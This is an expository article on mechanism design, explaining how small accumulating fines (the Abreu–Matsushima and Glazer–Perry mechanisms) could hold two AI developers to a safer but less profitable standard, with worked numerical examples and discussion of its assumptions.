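# Small accumulating penalties as a way to sustain a safer standard in repeated games

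## A safer standard that developers earn less from

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Economists use it, among other things, to work out how to hold competitors to a rule that they would all earn more by dropping. The simplest way is a penalty larger than the extra earnings. Small accumulating penalties are a possible substitute. They can be a modest charge each time someone breaks the rule, or one modest fine on whoever breaks it first, arranged so that small amounts have the same effect as a large one. The economists Dilip Abreu and Hitoshi Matsushima published the best-known design of this kind in 1992. Such designs are relevant to artificial intelligence because developers may have to choose between a slower standard that protects the public and a faster one that earns them more.

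Suppose two developers, A and B, must each adopt one of two technical standards without knowing which the other will pick. One standard, Safe, poses less risk to the public than the other, Fast. Each developer earns 100 if both choose Safe and 200 if both choose Fast. If they choose differently, their products do not work together and neither earns anything.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. Both developers choosing Safe is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing Fast, because a developer who switches alone earns nothing instead of 100 under Safe or 200 under Fast. Safe can therefore hold without any penalty, as long as each developer expects the other to stick to it. There is also an equilibrium in which each developer picks at random, choosing Safe two times in three.

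That expectation is fragile, for two reasons. First, both developers would earn 100 more if they both chose Fast. This makes Safe Pareto-inferior to Fast, meaning that another outcome is better for at least one player and worse for none. Second, Fast is the better bet for a developer who does not know what the other will do. If A thinks B is equally likely to choose either standard, Safe is worth 50 to A on average and Fast is worth 100, so game theorists call Fast risk-dominant. A should choose Safe only if the chance of B choosing Safe is above two thirds.

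Risk dominance is an imperfect guide to how people behave. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, pooled eight earlier experiments on games with two equilibria, one of which paid both players more. In treatments where the better-paying choice was not risk-dominant, the share of subjects making it by the eighth round ranged from zero to about 90%. It helped to look at a finer measure, the highest probability of a mismatch at which a choice is still worth making. For Safe that figure is only one third. Safe also lacks the attraction of higher pay, which the risky choice in those experiments always had. Sefton and Yavaş (1996), in *Abreu–Matsushima Mechanisms*, report a small trial of a game with payoffs of 480, 240 and 0, the same proportions as here. Twelve pairs played it once, with no fine, and 22 of the 24 players made the choice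 that corresponds to Fast.

### Why anyone would want Safe

Sefton and Yavaş remark that a planner who wants the lower-payoff equilibrium is trying to undermine an efficient result. That is right if only the players are affected, but AI development also affects other people. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), an analysis of coordination failures in labour markets and AI governance, treats faster AI development as a negative externality, a harm to people with no part in the decision. The payoffs of 100 and 200 do not include that harm. Together the developers earn 200 more on Fast than on Safe, so if Fast also causes the public more than 200 in expected harm, Safe is better overall even though both developers prefer Fast.

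The conflict shrinks if the developers bear enough of the risk themselves. Suppose that when both choose Fast, an accident may wipe out both developers' earnings. If the chance of an accident is one half, Fast earns each developer 100 on average, the same as Safe. Above one half, Safe is no longer Pareto-inferior, and it is also the better choice against an unpredictable rival. Fast is still an equilibrium unless an accident is certain, because a developer who switches to Safe alone earns nothing.

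Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a related pattern in a much richer model. Two firms continuously choose how fast to develop, and equal progress raises both firms' profits. But once the leading firm's capabilities exceed a slowly advancing safety threshold, both firms face a risk of disaster, which would end their profits for good. Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria in which each firm responds only to the current state of the race. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint restraint is not. When it is intermediate, racing and waiting for safety to catch up are both equilibria, and when it is high, only waiting is. In this model, the firms lose only their own profits in a disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to support if firms also took losses to society into account. Penalties are of interest when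 the firms' own exposure to disaster is too low to sustain restraint.

### Dominance, backward induction and discounting

A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy does better whatever the opponent does. Neither standard is dominated in the example, because the better choice depends on the opponent's. If a regulator fines only A 250 for choosing Fast, A loses 250 with Fast when B chooses Safe and 50 when B chooses Fast. Fast is then strictly dominated for A, because Safe gives A 100 when B chooses Safe and 0 when B chooses Fast.

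B faces no fine, but B can work out that A will choose Safe. Against Safe, B earns 100 by matching and nothing by not matching, so Fast, which was a reasonable choice for B at the outset, is now dominated. This reasoning is called iterated dominance. It removes dominated strategies, then those that become dominated as a result, until none remain to remove. *A Primer on Strategic Games* (Apt, 2011) gives the theorem that makes the procedure useful to a designer. If the procedure leaves each player in a finite game with exactly one strategy, those strategies form the only Nash equilibrium. B has to be confident that A is rational, however, and a longer chain of removals needs more layers of such confidence.

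Backward induction applies similar reasoning to moves made in order, finding the best choice at the last move and working back to the first. If A publicly chooses a standard before B does, B will match it, since a mismatch earns nothing. A can foresee this, so A is in effect choosing between 100 from Safe and 200 from Fast, and picks Fast. Letting the developers observe each other therefore does not by itself help Safe, and in this version it removes the uncertainty that might have kept a cautious developer on Safe. As Yildiz explains in *14.12 Game Theory Lecture Notes*, this reasoning assumes it is common knowledge that every player would act rationally at every point where they might move, including points that rational play would never reach.

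A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium in every part of the game that could be played as a game of its own, including parts that play never reaches. Suppose B announces, "I will choose Safe whatever A does." If A believes it, A's best reply is Safe, and the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. It is not subgame-perfect, because if A did choose Fast, B would have to turn down 200 and get nothing to keep the promise. This matters for penalties because a threat that nobody would carry out should not count as a deterrent.

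The discount factor is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a player gives to the next stage's payoff relative to the present one. With a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty of 10 at every stage, starting now and continuing forever, is worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 and so on, which adds up to 100, as much as the one-off gain from Fast. But if the developers also earn the extra 100 at every stage, their gain accumulates to 1,000, which is still ten times the penalty. Repetition alone is therefore not enough, and the rules have to make penalties accumulate faster than the gains they are meant to offset.

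### Three games, and what a penalty must do in each

The example is a coordination game, in which each developer wants to do what the other does. Discussions of AI races more often start from a prisoner's dilemma, in which a developer earns more from Fast whatever the rival does, yet both would be better off if both chose Safe. In a deadlock game, Fast is again the better choice whatever the rival does, but both developers are better off when both choose Fast than when both choose Safe. The table puts the three games on one scale. Its last two columns show how large a flat charge on each developer that chooses Fast would have to be to support Safe in a game played once.

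| Game | Both Safe | One on each | Both Fast | Charge that makes Safe an equilibrium | Charge that makes it the only one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination game | 100 each | 0 each | 200 each | None | More than 200 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 200 each | Safe 0, Fast 300 | 100 each | At least 100 | More than 100 |
| Deadlock game | 100 each | Safe 0, Fast 300 | 200 each | At least 200 | More than 200 |

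The coordination game and the deadlock game differ only in the payoff to a developer who goes Fast alone. If that developer earns nothing, because customers need compatible products, Safe is stable against any one defector. If the lone developer captures the market and earns 300, Safe collapses unless there is a penalty. Knowing only what the developers earn when they all make the same choice is not enough to tell which game they are in.

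In the prisoner's dilemma, a charge of just over 100 removes the temptation and leaves both developers better off than before, so they have reason to ask for it. They can also punish each other if they meet repeatedly, since a return to Fast hurts both. Neither point holds in the deadlock game. An effective charge leaves each developer with 100 less than they would have earned on Fast, and a developer who threatens "if you go Fast, so will I for ever after" is offering the rival higher earnings. The coordination game shares that difficulty. Neither developer is tempted to switch there as long as the other stays put, so the penalty has to change what each expects the other to do.

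Smaller charges do have some effect in the coordination game. Above 50, Safe becomes the better bet against a rival who might choose either. Above 100, both developers earn less after the charge if they both choose Fast than if they both choose Safe. Fast remains an equilibrium until the charge passes 200, because a developer who switches to Safe alone gives up 200 in earnings before the charge. That amount is twice what each developer gains, before the charge, when both switch from Safe to Fast.

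The running example is a coordination game, like a stag hunt, but the designer wants the equilibrium that pays the developers less. In a stag hunt, the equilibrium the designer wants pays both players more, and the only obstacle is that they may not trust each other to aim for it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) observe in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not the other way around. Building trust is a good remedy for a stag hunt. In the running example, two developers who trusted each other completely could agree to move to Fast together. A Nash equilibrium doesn't rule this out, because its definition considers only one player's change at a time.

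Researchers disagree about which of these games AI developers are in. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark built from game-theoretic scenarios, matches capability races to the prisoner's dilemma, the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt, and standard-setting to coordination games. *The Tragedy of Productivity* argues that developers do better by accelerating whatever their competitors do. That would rule out a coordination game, but it fits both a prisoner's dilemma and a deadlock game.

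The answer can also change with the amount of risk developers carry. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) built a race in which each round is a deadlock game. Two players who choose the unsafe option earn 2 each, and two who choose the safe one earn 1 each. If only one player is unsafe, that player earns 2.4 and the other earns 0.6. The race lasts nine rounds on average and carries a prize of 100, which the players split if they tie. A player who wins or ties may suffer a setback and lose everything, and the probability of this rises with the share of unsafe choices. Two players who are always safe expect 59 each. If both are always unsafe, each expects 68 multiplied by the chance of avoiding the setback.

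If players can only be always safe or always unsafe, the whole race is a deadlock game until the setback risk for constant unsafe play reaches about 13%. From there to about 52% it is a prisoner's dilemma, because both players would do better if both were safe, but a lone unsafe player would do better still. Between 52% and 92%, mutual safety and mutual unsafe play are both equilibria, and above 92% only mutual safety is. The private risk acts much like a penalty on unsafe play, and it has to be roughly four times as large to make mutual safety an equilibrium as to make it better for both players than mutual unsafe play. These figures depend on limiting players to those two strategies. When Fernández Domingos and Han let players copy their rival's previous move, unconditional safety was not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels they tested (10%, 60% and 90%).

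### The question for small penalties

A penalty is small here if it is less than 100, the amount each developer in the running example gains when both move from Safe to Fast. In the coordination game, Safe is an equilibrium even without a penalty. In a deadlock game, a one-off penalty has to reach 200 to make Safe an equilibrium, so it is not obvious that a small penalty can do so. Whether a small penalty can make Safe the only equilibrium is a harder question in both games, and it matters most to a regulator when everyone starts out expecting Fast. In that case, having Safe as a second equilibrium does not help unless something moves the developers to it.

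The table shows that no flat charge below 100 on a single choice can do this. The same money might do more if the game were split into many parts, if only the first developer to leave Safe were fined, or if charges recurred while each developer watched what the other had done. According to Abreu and Matsushima, any fine above zero is enough in theory for the coordination game, if the designer can split it into enough pieces.

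## The Abreu–Matsushima mechanism

In economics, implementation theory studies how to write rules so that every solution of the resulting game gives the outcome the designer wants. Earlier work often removed unwanted equilibria with artificial devices such as the "integer game", in which players who disagree compete to name the highest number. Since there is no highest number, their disagreement can never settle into an equilibrium. Abreu and Matsushima (1992), in *Virtual Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies*, instead used iterated dominance in a finite game. Their general theorem is for three or more players, but the central idea also works with two. Glazer and Rosenthal (1992), in *A Note on Abreu-Matsushima Mechanisms*, illustrated the idea with a coordination game like the running example, because they doubted that real players would follow the reasoning to its end.

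### Ten pieces and one fine

The mechanism changes the game in two ways. First, the designer divides the game into T equal pieces. With ten pieces, each piece pays each developer 20 if both choose Fast in it, 10 if both choose Safe and nothing if they choose differently. The pieces could be ten equally valuable products, each of which needs a standard. Each developer submits a list of ten choices without seeing the other's list, and the designer compares the two lists piece by piece.

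Second, the designer fines only the developer whose list shows Fast earlier. If Fast first appears in the same piece of both lists, both developers pay. Nobody pays this fine more than once.

Katok, Sefton and Yavas (2002), in *Implementation by Iterative Dominance and Backward Induction*, explain the rules with a fine of 50. Suppose A chooses Fast in all ten pieces, while B chooses Safe in the first and Fast in the other nine. Each earns nothing in the first piece and 20 in each of the others, or 180 in total. A was the first to choose Fast, so A pays 50 and keeps 130. B pays no fine and keeps 180. If B had also chosen Fast in all ten, both would have earned 200, paid 50 and kept 150. By choosing Safe in the first piece, B gives up 20 in earnings but avoids the fine of 50.

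The rules also fit in a formula. Let xₖ be 1 if a developer chooses Fast in piece k and 0 if the developer chooses Safe, and let yₖ be the same for the rival. In slightly different notation from that of Katok and colleagues, the developer's payoff is

Σ [xₖyₖ · 200/T + (1 − xₖ)(1 − yₖ) · 100/T] − Σ xₖsₖF

where both sums run over all the pieces from 1 to T. The first sum is what the developer earns from the pieces, and the second is the fine. The term sₖ works as a switch. It starts at 1, and after that

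sₖ = sₖ₋₁(1 − xₖ₋₁)(1 − yₖ₋₁)

so it stays at 1 only while both developers have chosen Safe in every earlier piece. Once either of them chooses Fast, it drops to 0 for both and stays there. In the example, the switch is on in the first piece, where A chooses Fast and pays. It is off by the second piece, where B chooses Fast for the first time.

### Removing Fast one piece at a time

If the rest of A's list stays the same, A does better by opening with Safe than with Fast, whatever B opens with. If B opens with Fast, A gives up 20 by opening with Safe but saves 50 because only B then pays the fine, so A gains 30 overall. If B opens with Safe, A earns 10 by opening with Safe and nothing by opening with Fast. A might still pay the fine for choosing Fast later in the list, but opening with Fast would make the fine certain, so A gains at least 10 by opening with Safe.

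In both cases, opening with Safe is better, whatever the two lists contain after the first piece. So every list that opens with Fast is strictly dominated by the same list with Safe first.

The argument has to begin with the first piece, because Fast can be the best choice in a later one. If the rival opens with Fast, the fine no longer applies by the fifth piece, for example, and a developer does best to match whatever the rival chooses there. Even a list such as Safe, Fast and then Safe eight times survives the first round of removals, because it is the best reply to a rival whose list is the same except that it opens with Fast.

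But if A is sure that B will not submit a dominated list, A can expect B's list to start with Safe. The switch is then still on when they reach the second piece, and A faces the same comparison there. Choosing Safe gives up 20 and saves 50 if B chooses Fast, and gains at least 10 if B chooses Safe. This eliminates lists with Fast in second place, and the same reasoning then applies to the third piece.

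With ten pieces there are 1,024 possible lists. Each round removes half of the remaining lists, so after ten rounds only the list with Safe in every piece is left. In the last piece, the incentive to match a Safe rival is stronger than before, because there is no later piece in which the developer might incur the fine anyway. Safe earns 10 there, while Fast earns nothing and costs 50.

Iterated dominance has left each developer with one list, Safe throughout, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to choose it. This eliminates the equilibrium in which both developers choose Fast and the one in which they choose at random.

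The table shows the same pressure by giving A's best reply to each of several lists B might submit, assuming B stays with Fast after first choosing it. The payoffs are for ten pieces and are net of the fine, which is 50.

| B first chooses Fast in | A's best reply is to first choose Fast in | A keeps | B keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece 1 | Piece 2 | 180 | 130 |
| Piece 2 | Piece 3 | 170 | 120 |
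| Piece 5 | Piece 6 | 140 | 90 |
| Piece 9 | Piece 10 | 100 | 50 |
| Piece 10 | Never | 90 | 40 |
| Never | Never | 100 | 100 |

Each developer wants to switch to Fast exactly one piece after the other does. They cannot both do that, so they keep postponing the switch until no pieces are left and neither ever chooses Fast.

The developers still prefer both choosing Fast throughout to both choosing Safe, since each would keep 150 after the fine, compared with 100 from Safe. But neither can rely on the other to choose Fast throughout, because whoever holds back for one piece gains 30. The mechanism has turned a coordination game into something close to a prisoner's dilemma, in which the developers cannot sustain the outcome they jointly prefer. If they could sign a binding agreement, they would choose Fast in every piece and pay the fines. A fine above 100 would remove the incentive to make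 such an agreement, but it would no longer be small.

### How small the fine can be

The size of the fine matters at only one point in the proof, where it must exceed what a developer gives up in a single piece by choosing Safe when the rival chooses Fast. That amount is 200/T, so the condition is F > 200/T.

With ten pieces, the fine has to be above 20. A fine of 50 is enough with five pieces but not with four. Sefton and Yavaş report that both sides of the original debate discussed a version with 100 pieces. At the payoffs used here, that version needs a fine of just over 2. A fine of 1 is enough with 201 pieces or more. Any fine above zero can support Safe if there are enough pieces.

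Below the threshold, the elimination cannot start. Suppose there are ten pieces and the fine is 15. A developer who holds back against a rival who opens with Fast now loses 20 to avoid a fine of 15, so it does best to copy the rival's list exactly. Sefton and Yavaş point out the same thing about one of their games, which had too few pieces for its fine. In the ten-piece example, any of the 1,024 lists is an equilibrium if both developers submit it, including Fast throughout, which leaves each of them with 185.

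The fine does not accumulate, so a developer pays at most 50 however many pieces there are. Cutting the game into more pieces reduces the gain at stake in each one, from 200 in the uncut game to 20 with ten pieces and 2 with a hundred, until a modest fine outweighs it. The designer can reuse the same threat because it rules out Fast in the first piece, so nobody has triggered it and it is still in force in the second, and so on.

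Suppose instead that a regulator charged 5 for every choice of Fast. A developer who chose Fast in all ten pieces would again pay 50. But choosing Safe alone in a piece would save a developer only 5 and lose them 20, so both choosing Fast would remain an equilibrium. To rule Fast out in this way, the regulator would have to charge more than 20 per piece, or more than 200 over the whole game, which is no cheaper than the flat charge on an uncut game. The saving comes from putting the whole fine on whoever chooses Fast first, so that each developer can escape it by waiting.

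In equilibrium, both developers submit Safe throughout, earn 100, and pay nothing. The designer must still be able and willing to collect the fine, since the developers choose Safe only because they expect to pay if they do not.

A smaller fine requires more pieces, and therefore more layers of confidence in the other developer's rationality. It also reduces the gain from getting each step right. With 100 pieces and a fine of 3, a developer who opens with Safe gains 1 if the other opens with Fast, and possibly no more than 1 if the other opens with Safe. Raising the fine to 50 increases the first gain to 48, but the second may still be as little as 1, which is the gain for a developer who would pay the fine in a later piece anyway.

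### The Glazer–Perry version

The mechanism works only if players cannot see each other's choices before submitting their own, as Glazer and Perry (1996) point out in *Virtual Implementation in Backwards Induction*. This may be hard to guarantee, particularly when players can gain by revealing their choices. Glazer and Perry wanted a version in which players move in turn and in full view of each other. They also thought that players would find backward induction easier to follow than a long series of eliminations.

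The original mechanism needs changes to work when choices are made in the open. Suppose A makes each choice first and B sees it before replying. A could open with Fast and accept the fine of 50. B would answer with Safe in the first piece, because matching A would earn B 20 but also bring a fine of 50. The fine would then no longer apply, so A could choose Fast in the other nine pieces and B would follow. A would keep 130, compared with 100 from Safe, and B would keep 180.

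Glazer and Perry's solution is to fine the last player to depart from the target instead of the first. Katok and colleagues apply this to the coordination game, again with T = 10 and F = 50. A chooses first, B observes that choice before making its own, and they continue alternating for a total of twenty moves. The ten parts of the game are now stages rather than pieces, because each developer knows what happened in the earlier ones. Since the developers never move simultaneously, only one can be the last to choose Fast, and only that developer pays the fine.

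If A chooses Fast in every stage and B does so in all but the tenth, each earns 180. A was the last to choose Fast, so A pays the fine of 50 and keeps 130. A can no longer incur the fine at the start and then disregard it, because who pays depends on what both developers do through the last stage.

The reasoning begins with the final move, which is B's. If A has just chosen Fast, B can either choose Fast too, earning 20 and paying the fine of 50, or choose Safe, earning nothing and leaving A with the fine. Safe is better by 30. If A has just chosen Safe, B earns 10 from Safe and nothing from Fast. B may already be due to pay the fine because of an earlier choice of Fast, but choosing Fast now would make the fine certain, so Safe is better by at least 10. B will therefore choose Safe on the final move, whatever has happened before.

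A can foresee this when making the preceding move. Because B will choose Safe, choosing Fast would earn A nothing in the tenth stage and would make A the last to choose Fast. So A also chooses Safe.

Both developers now know that the tenth stage will be Safe regardless of what they do in the ninth. B's move in the ninth stage is then the last at which B might choose Fast, and B faces the same comparison as in the tenth. The same argument applies to each earlier move, back through all twenty to A's opening choice, so the only backward-induction outcome is Safe in every stage. In the running example without a fine, the same kind of reasoning led both developers to Fast, because B would match whatever A chose first.

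The threshold is again F > 200/T, and the fine must be this large to stop B from matching A's choice of Fast. Only B can respond to a choice the other developer has already made. Once A knows that B will answer Fast with Safe, A has no reason to choose Fast.

The prediction also covers mistakes. If A chose Fast in the third stage, B would reply with Safe and both would choose Safe from the fourth stage on. Each would have lost 10 in earnings, and A would pay the fine at the end. Neither developer has to carry out a costly threat to get the other to return to Safe.

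Glazer and Perry prove a more general result for games with more than two players. Their fine has to exceed the largest gain that any player could make from a change in the outcome, divided by the number of stages. As in Abreu and Matsushima's general theorem, the designer can make the probability of the desired outcome as close to one as they like, which is what "virtual" means in both titles. Abreu and Matsushima (1994), in *Exact Implementation*, later achieved the desired outcome with certainty for three or more players, still with arbitrarily small fines. They used weak dominance, which also removes a strategy if another never does worse and sometimes does better. The two-developer example doesn't need this extension, because the designer already knows that the target is Safe and the rules lead to it with certainty.

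### What the small fine leaves to the game itself

Matsushima (2000), in *Small Verifiability in Long-Term Relationships*, compares the two designs and notes that small fines can remove the unwanted equilibria whether or not players' messages are hidden. He adds that the designer's desired outcome is already an equilibrium before any fine. The coordination game meets that condition, since a developer who is the only one to leave Safe earns nothing.

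The deadlock game does not meet this condition. A developer who submits Fast throughout while its rival submits Safe earns 300, pays the fine of 50 once and keeps 250, compared with 100 from submitting Safe. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same developer also keeps 250, compared with 200 from submitting Safe. Dividing either game into more pieces makes no difference, because the developer collects the extra earnings in every piece and still pays only one fine.

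## What the theory requires of the designer and the players

Abreu and Matsushima proved their 1992 theorem for a harder problem than the two-developer example. In their problem, the right outcome depends on what the players want, which the designer does not know.

The theorem is about social choice functions, which assign the designer's preferred outcome to each possible combination of the players' preferences. The outcome may be a lottery, such as a 70% chance of one policy and a 30% chance of another. Abreu and Matsushima assume a finite number of possible combinations and what they call "very weak" restrictions on preferences. They show that with three or more players, a designer can virtually implement any social choice function in iteratively undominated strategies, those that survive iterated dominance.

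To implement a function x virtually, the designer needs, for every ε above zero, a function y whose lotteries are within ε of those of x for every combination of preferences. The designer must also be able to write rules under which iterated dominance leads to exactly what y prescribes. *Virtual Implementation in Nash Equilibrium* (Sen and Abreu, 1991) had already used this approximation with Nash equilibrium. The 1992 result does not depend on players expecting the right equilibrium, and it also covers players who choose at random, whom some earlier work had left out.

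Having three players helps because the designer can compare their reports. With only two, the designer cannot tell which one is wrong if they contradict each other about the facts. Two players are enough in the running example because the designer doesn't need to ask them anything.

### Maskin monotonicity

The older approach tries to make the desired outcome itself the only Nash equilibrium outcome. In 1977, the economist Eric Maskin identified a condition, Maskin monotonicity, that any social choice function must meet for this to be possible. Suppose the function selects outcome *a*, and preferences then change without *a* falling below any outcome it used to match or beat in anyone's ranking. The function must then still select *a*. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) gives the short proof. Nobody wanted to depart from the equilibrium that produced *a* before the change, so nobody wants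 to afterwards, and *a* is still an equilibrium outcome.

A sensible rule can fail this condition, as an example in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) shows. A buyer and a seller both know whether a good is worth 14 or 10 to the buyer, but a court does not. They want a contract under which the buyer always gets the good and pays exactly what it is worth.

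Suppose the good is worth 10 and the contract leads to a sale at 10. If the good were worth 14 instead, the buyer would value that sale 4 more. The buyer's value for any other deal would rise by at most 4, because the most the buyer can get from a deal is the good for certain. Since the seller cares only about the price, the sale at 10 does not fall in either party's ranking. It therefore remains an equilibrium outcome even though the price should now be 14.

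A rule that differs from the old one only with a small probability ε avoids the problem. With that probability, the contract ignores the usual price and lets the buyer choose whether to take the good for 12. A buyer who values the good at 10 refuses. The new rule is monotonic because the outcome for a low-value good now includes a small chance of this refusal, and a buyer who values the good at 14 would rather accept. Abreu and Matsushima's general mechanism similarly uses small lotteries to give each player a strict incentive to report their own preferences truthfully. The designer can then check what players report about one another.

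If a regulator wants Safe whatever the developers prefer, its target never changes and is therefore monotonic. Monotonicity could matter if the regulator wanted Safe only when Fast was dangerous and relied on the developers to reveal whether it was. But if the danger fell entirely on the public, even virtual implementation would not help, because the developers' payoffs would be the same whether or not Fast was dangerous, and a social choice function can respond only to differences in preferences.

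### When developers are unsure of each other's payoffs

The 1992 theorem assumes complete information, which means the players know one another's preferences even if the designer does not. In the running example, A needs this knowledge from the second piece on, because the elimination there relies on B having had a reason to open with Safe.

Suppose there are ten pieces and the fine is 50, but each developer has a probability p of being a high-stakes type that earns 60, instead of 20, in every piece where both choose Fast. Each knows only its own type. Against a rival who opens with Fast, a high-stakes developer would rather match and pay the fine, because that leaves it with 10 instead of nothing. But it knows that an ordinary rival will open with Safe. Opening with Safe rather than Fast earns it at least 10 more against an ordinary rival and at most 10 less against another high-stakes one.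 So Safe is better as long as p is below one half, and the same reasoning works for all ten pieces. Above one half, the argument can fail at the first piece.

The mechanism can therefore work despite a good deal of uncertainty, but a smaller fine reduces the margin. With 100 pieces, a fine of 3 and the same total stakes, p must be below one quarter.

Some related mechanisms are more vulnerable to small doubts. Chung and Ely (2003) studied mechanisms that rely on Nash equilibria in which nobody uses a weakly dominated strategy. If such a mechanism implements a rule that is not Maskin monotonic, slight uncertainty about payoffs can bring back an unwanted equilibrium. Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Maskin meets Abreu and Matsushima*, point out that this applies to Abreu and Matsushima's 1994 mechanism for exact implementation. That mechanism uses weak dominance, which allows ties,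 and a slight doubt can break a tie. The 1992 mechanism uses strict dominance, so the objection probably does not apply to it.

In *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, Aghion and colleagues examined another way around monotonicity, Moore and Repullo's (1988) mechanism in which the players move in stages. In the sale example, the buyer announces the quality and pays 14 for "high" or 10 for "low". If the buyer announces "low", the seller may challenge. If the seller does, the buyer pays a fine of 9 and can buy the good for 6. If the buyer accepts, the seller receives both the 6 and the fine. If the buyer refuses, the seller also pays a fine of 9, and each of them has an even chance of getting the good.

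When the good is worth 14, a buyer who lied will accept the offer, because accepting gains 8 and a half chance of getting the good is worth only 7. The seller therefore makes 15 by challenging, instead of 10, and the buyer ends up with −1, instead of the 0 from telling the truth. When the good is worth 10, the buyer would refuse the offer and the seller would lose money by challenging, so an honest buyer can expect not to be challenged.

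This works only if both sides are sure of the quality. Suppose instead that each has a very accurate signal of it, and the buyer's is more accurate. A seller who expects buyers to be honest will believe an announcement of "low" even after receiving a high signal, and will not challenge it. A buyer with a high signal can then safely lie. Aghion and colleagues show that the buyer does not always tell the truth in any pure-strategy equilibrium, however accurate the signals are. They also prove that arbitrarily small doubts can create an unwanted equilibrium in any finite mechanism with stages that relies on subgame-perfect equilibrium to implement a non-monotonic rule exactly.

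In the Abreu–Matsushima mechanism, developers submit their lists simultaneously, so neither can draw conclusions from the other's moves. They can in Glazer and Perry's version, where moves are visible, but B's final move depends only on B's own payoffs, whatever B has inferred about A. The general result of Aghion and colleagues also doesn't cover a fixed target of Safe, because it concerns non-monotonic rules and that target is monotonic.

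Chen and colleagues show that a designer who can use both lotteries and money can implement a social choice function exactly in Nash equilibrium with a finite mechanism if and only if the function is Maskin monotonic. The result holds for two or more players, even if they choose at random, and nobody pays anything in equilibrium. It also holds under slight uncertainty about payoffs.

In their mechanism, each player reports their own preferences and, separately, everyone's preferences. If the reports about everyone agree, the designer carries out the matching outcome unless a player's report about their own preferences amounts to a challenge. A successful challenge leads to an outcome the player would prefer only if the agreed report were false. As in Abreu and Matsushima's work, small lotteries give players a reason to be truthful when it matters.

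The basic version may need large fines. With three or more players and a somewhat stronger form of monotonicity, Chen and colleagues can make the fines as small as they like. They can also do this with two players if some outcome is always the worst for both. A mismatch is such an outcome in the coordination game, but the deadlock game has none because the mismatch that is worst for A is best for B.

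Unlike in the 1992 theorem, the designer gets the exact outcome but can pursue only monotonic goals. The players also need correct expectations about each other's strategies, which iterated dominance does not assume from the start.

Virtual implementation does not require complete information either. Artemov, Kunimoto and Serrano (2007), in *Robust Virtual Implementation with Incomplete Information*, obtain a broad result for players who are unsure of each other's preferences. The result requires at least three alternatives and a social choice function that gives players no reason to misreport their private information. It still fixes each player's initial beliefs about the others' preferences, but not what players believe about those beliefs.

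### Confidence in the other developer's reasoning

The theory assumes common knowledge of rationality, which means that all players are rational, all of them know this, all of them know that they all know it, and so on without limit. The elimination can therefore use as many of these layers of knowledge as it needs.

Glazer and Rosenthal doubted that players would reason this way. Abreu and Matsushima (1992), in *A response to Glazer and Rosenthal*, answered that the known paradoxes of common knowledge do not apply to simultaneous games, because they arise when a player sees a move that no rational player would have made and has to decide what to think of the person who made it. Abreu and Matsushima also suggested teaching players how to solve the mechanism.

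Alon, Rudov and Yariv (2021), in *Dominance Solvability in Random Games*, argue that such teaching would often be useful. They studied how often iterated dominance leads to a single solution when payoffs are random. By their formula, it does so in 75% of games where both players have two actions, and in about 35% where one has two actions and the other has ten. The games it solves also take more rounds of elimination as the number of actions grows. They find Abreu and Matsushima's theorem more remarkable because it achieves so much with such an unusual kind of game.

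Teaching does not help if A suspects that B has not understood the lesson. Suppose A thinks that B will choose Fast throughout with probability q, and Safe throughout otherwise. A's best alternative to Safe throughout is to open with Safe and then switch to Fast. With ten pieces and a fine of 50, this earns A 180 if B chooses Fast and loses A 40 if B chooses Safe. A should therefore choose Safe throughout if q is below about 44%, compared with 33% in the original game with no fine.

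With 100 pieces and a fine of 3, the limit is 34%. In theory, this version works as well as the one with ten pieces and a fine of 50, but it does almost nothing to reassure a developer who thinks the other developer may not follow the reasoning.

### Committing to the fine

If the developers think there is a 30% chance that the regulator will collect the fine, a fine of 50 deters them only as much as a guaranteed fine of 15, which is too small to start the elimination with ten pieces. The chance has to be above 40% with ten pieces, but only above 4% with 100. More pieces can therefore make up for weak enforcement, just as they can for a small fine.

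A regulator who has announced a fine may still have reasons not to collect it. If both developers have already chosen Fast, taking 50 from each does not undo the harm to the public. Developers who are sure that the regulator would not collect the fine have the same incentives as in the original game.

The general theorem needs a stronger commitment, because the designer must sometimes carry out an unattractive lottery even when everyone has behaved as intended. Aghion and colleagues note that this gives the parties a reason to renegotiate, and that Abreu and Matsushima acknowledged the problem. The running example has no lotteries, but the developers have a similar reason to renegotiate, since both would earn more if the regulator dropped the scheme.

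The fine also has to be in something the players value. According to *A New Necessary Condition for Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies*, the available results assume that players value a money-like good separately from the outcome, and designers need assumptions of this kind.

### If developers can leave

Abreu and Matsushima's theorem assumes a fixed set of players. Suppose instead that A can leave the scheme and publicly commit to Fast. If B stays in and chooses Safe throughout, it earns nothing. If B stays in but chooses Fast, it earns 200 and pays the fine of 50, keeping 150. B will therefore abandon Safe as well, and A will keep 200, twice what it would have earned under the scheme.

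Aghion and colleagues point out that a designer can make participation worthwhile by paying players a constant amount in advance, which does not affect what they do once they have joined. In the running example, a developer who expects to earn 200 outside the scheme would want at least 100 to join. The regulator would then spend at least 200 on the two developers, even if a fine of 2 or 3 were enough to keep them playing Safe. The scheme is therefore cheap only if the regulator can make participation compulsory.

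### Side contracts

With ten pieces and a fine of 50, the developers would each keep 150 if they both played Fast throughout, compared with 100 from Safe. They can't reach this outcome through a promise that nobody can enforce, because each still gains by waiting one piece longer than the other.

A binding contract can remove that gain by imposing damages. Either developer can gain at most 30 by breaking the agreement, so damages of just over 30 are enough to restore Fast throughout as an equilibrium. In general, the damages have to exceed F − 200/T, which is the fine minus the earnings at stake in one piece. With 100 pieces and a fine of 3, they only have to exceed 1, and each developer would keep 197. A smaller fine therefore gives the developers more to gain from a side contract and makes the contract easier to enforce.

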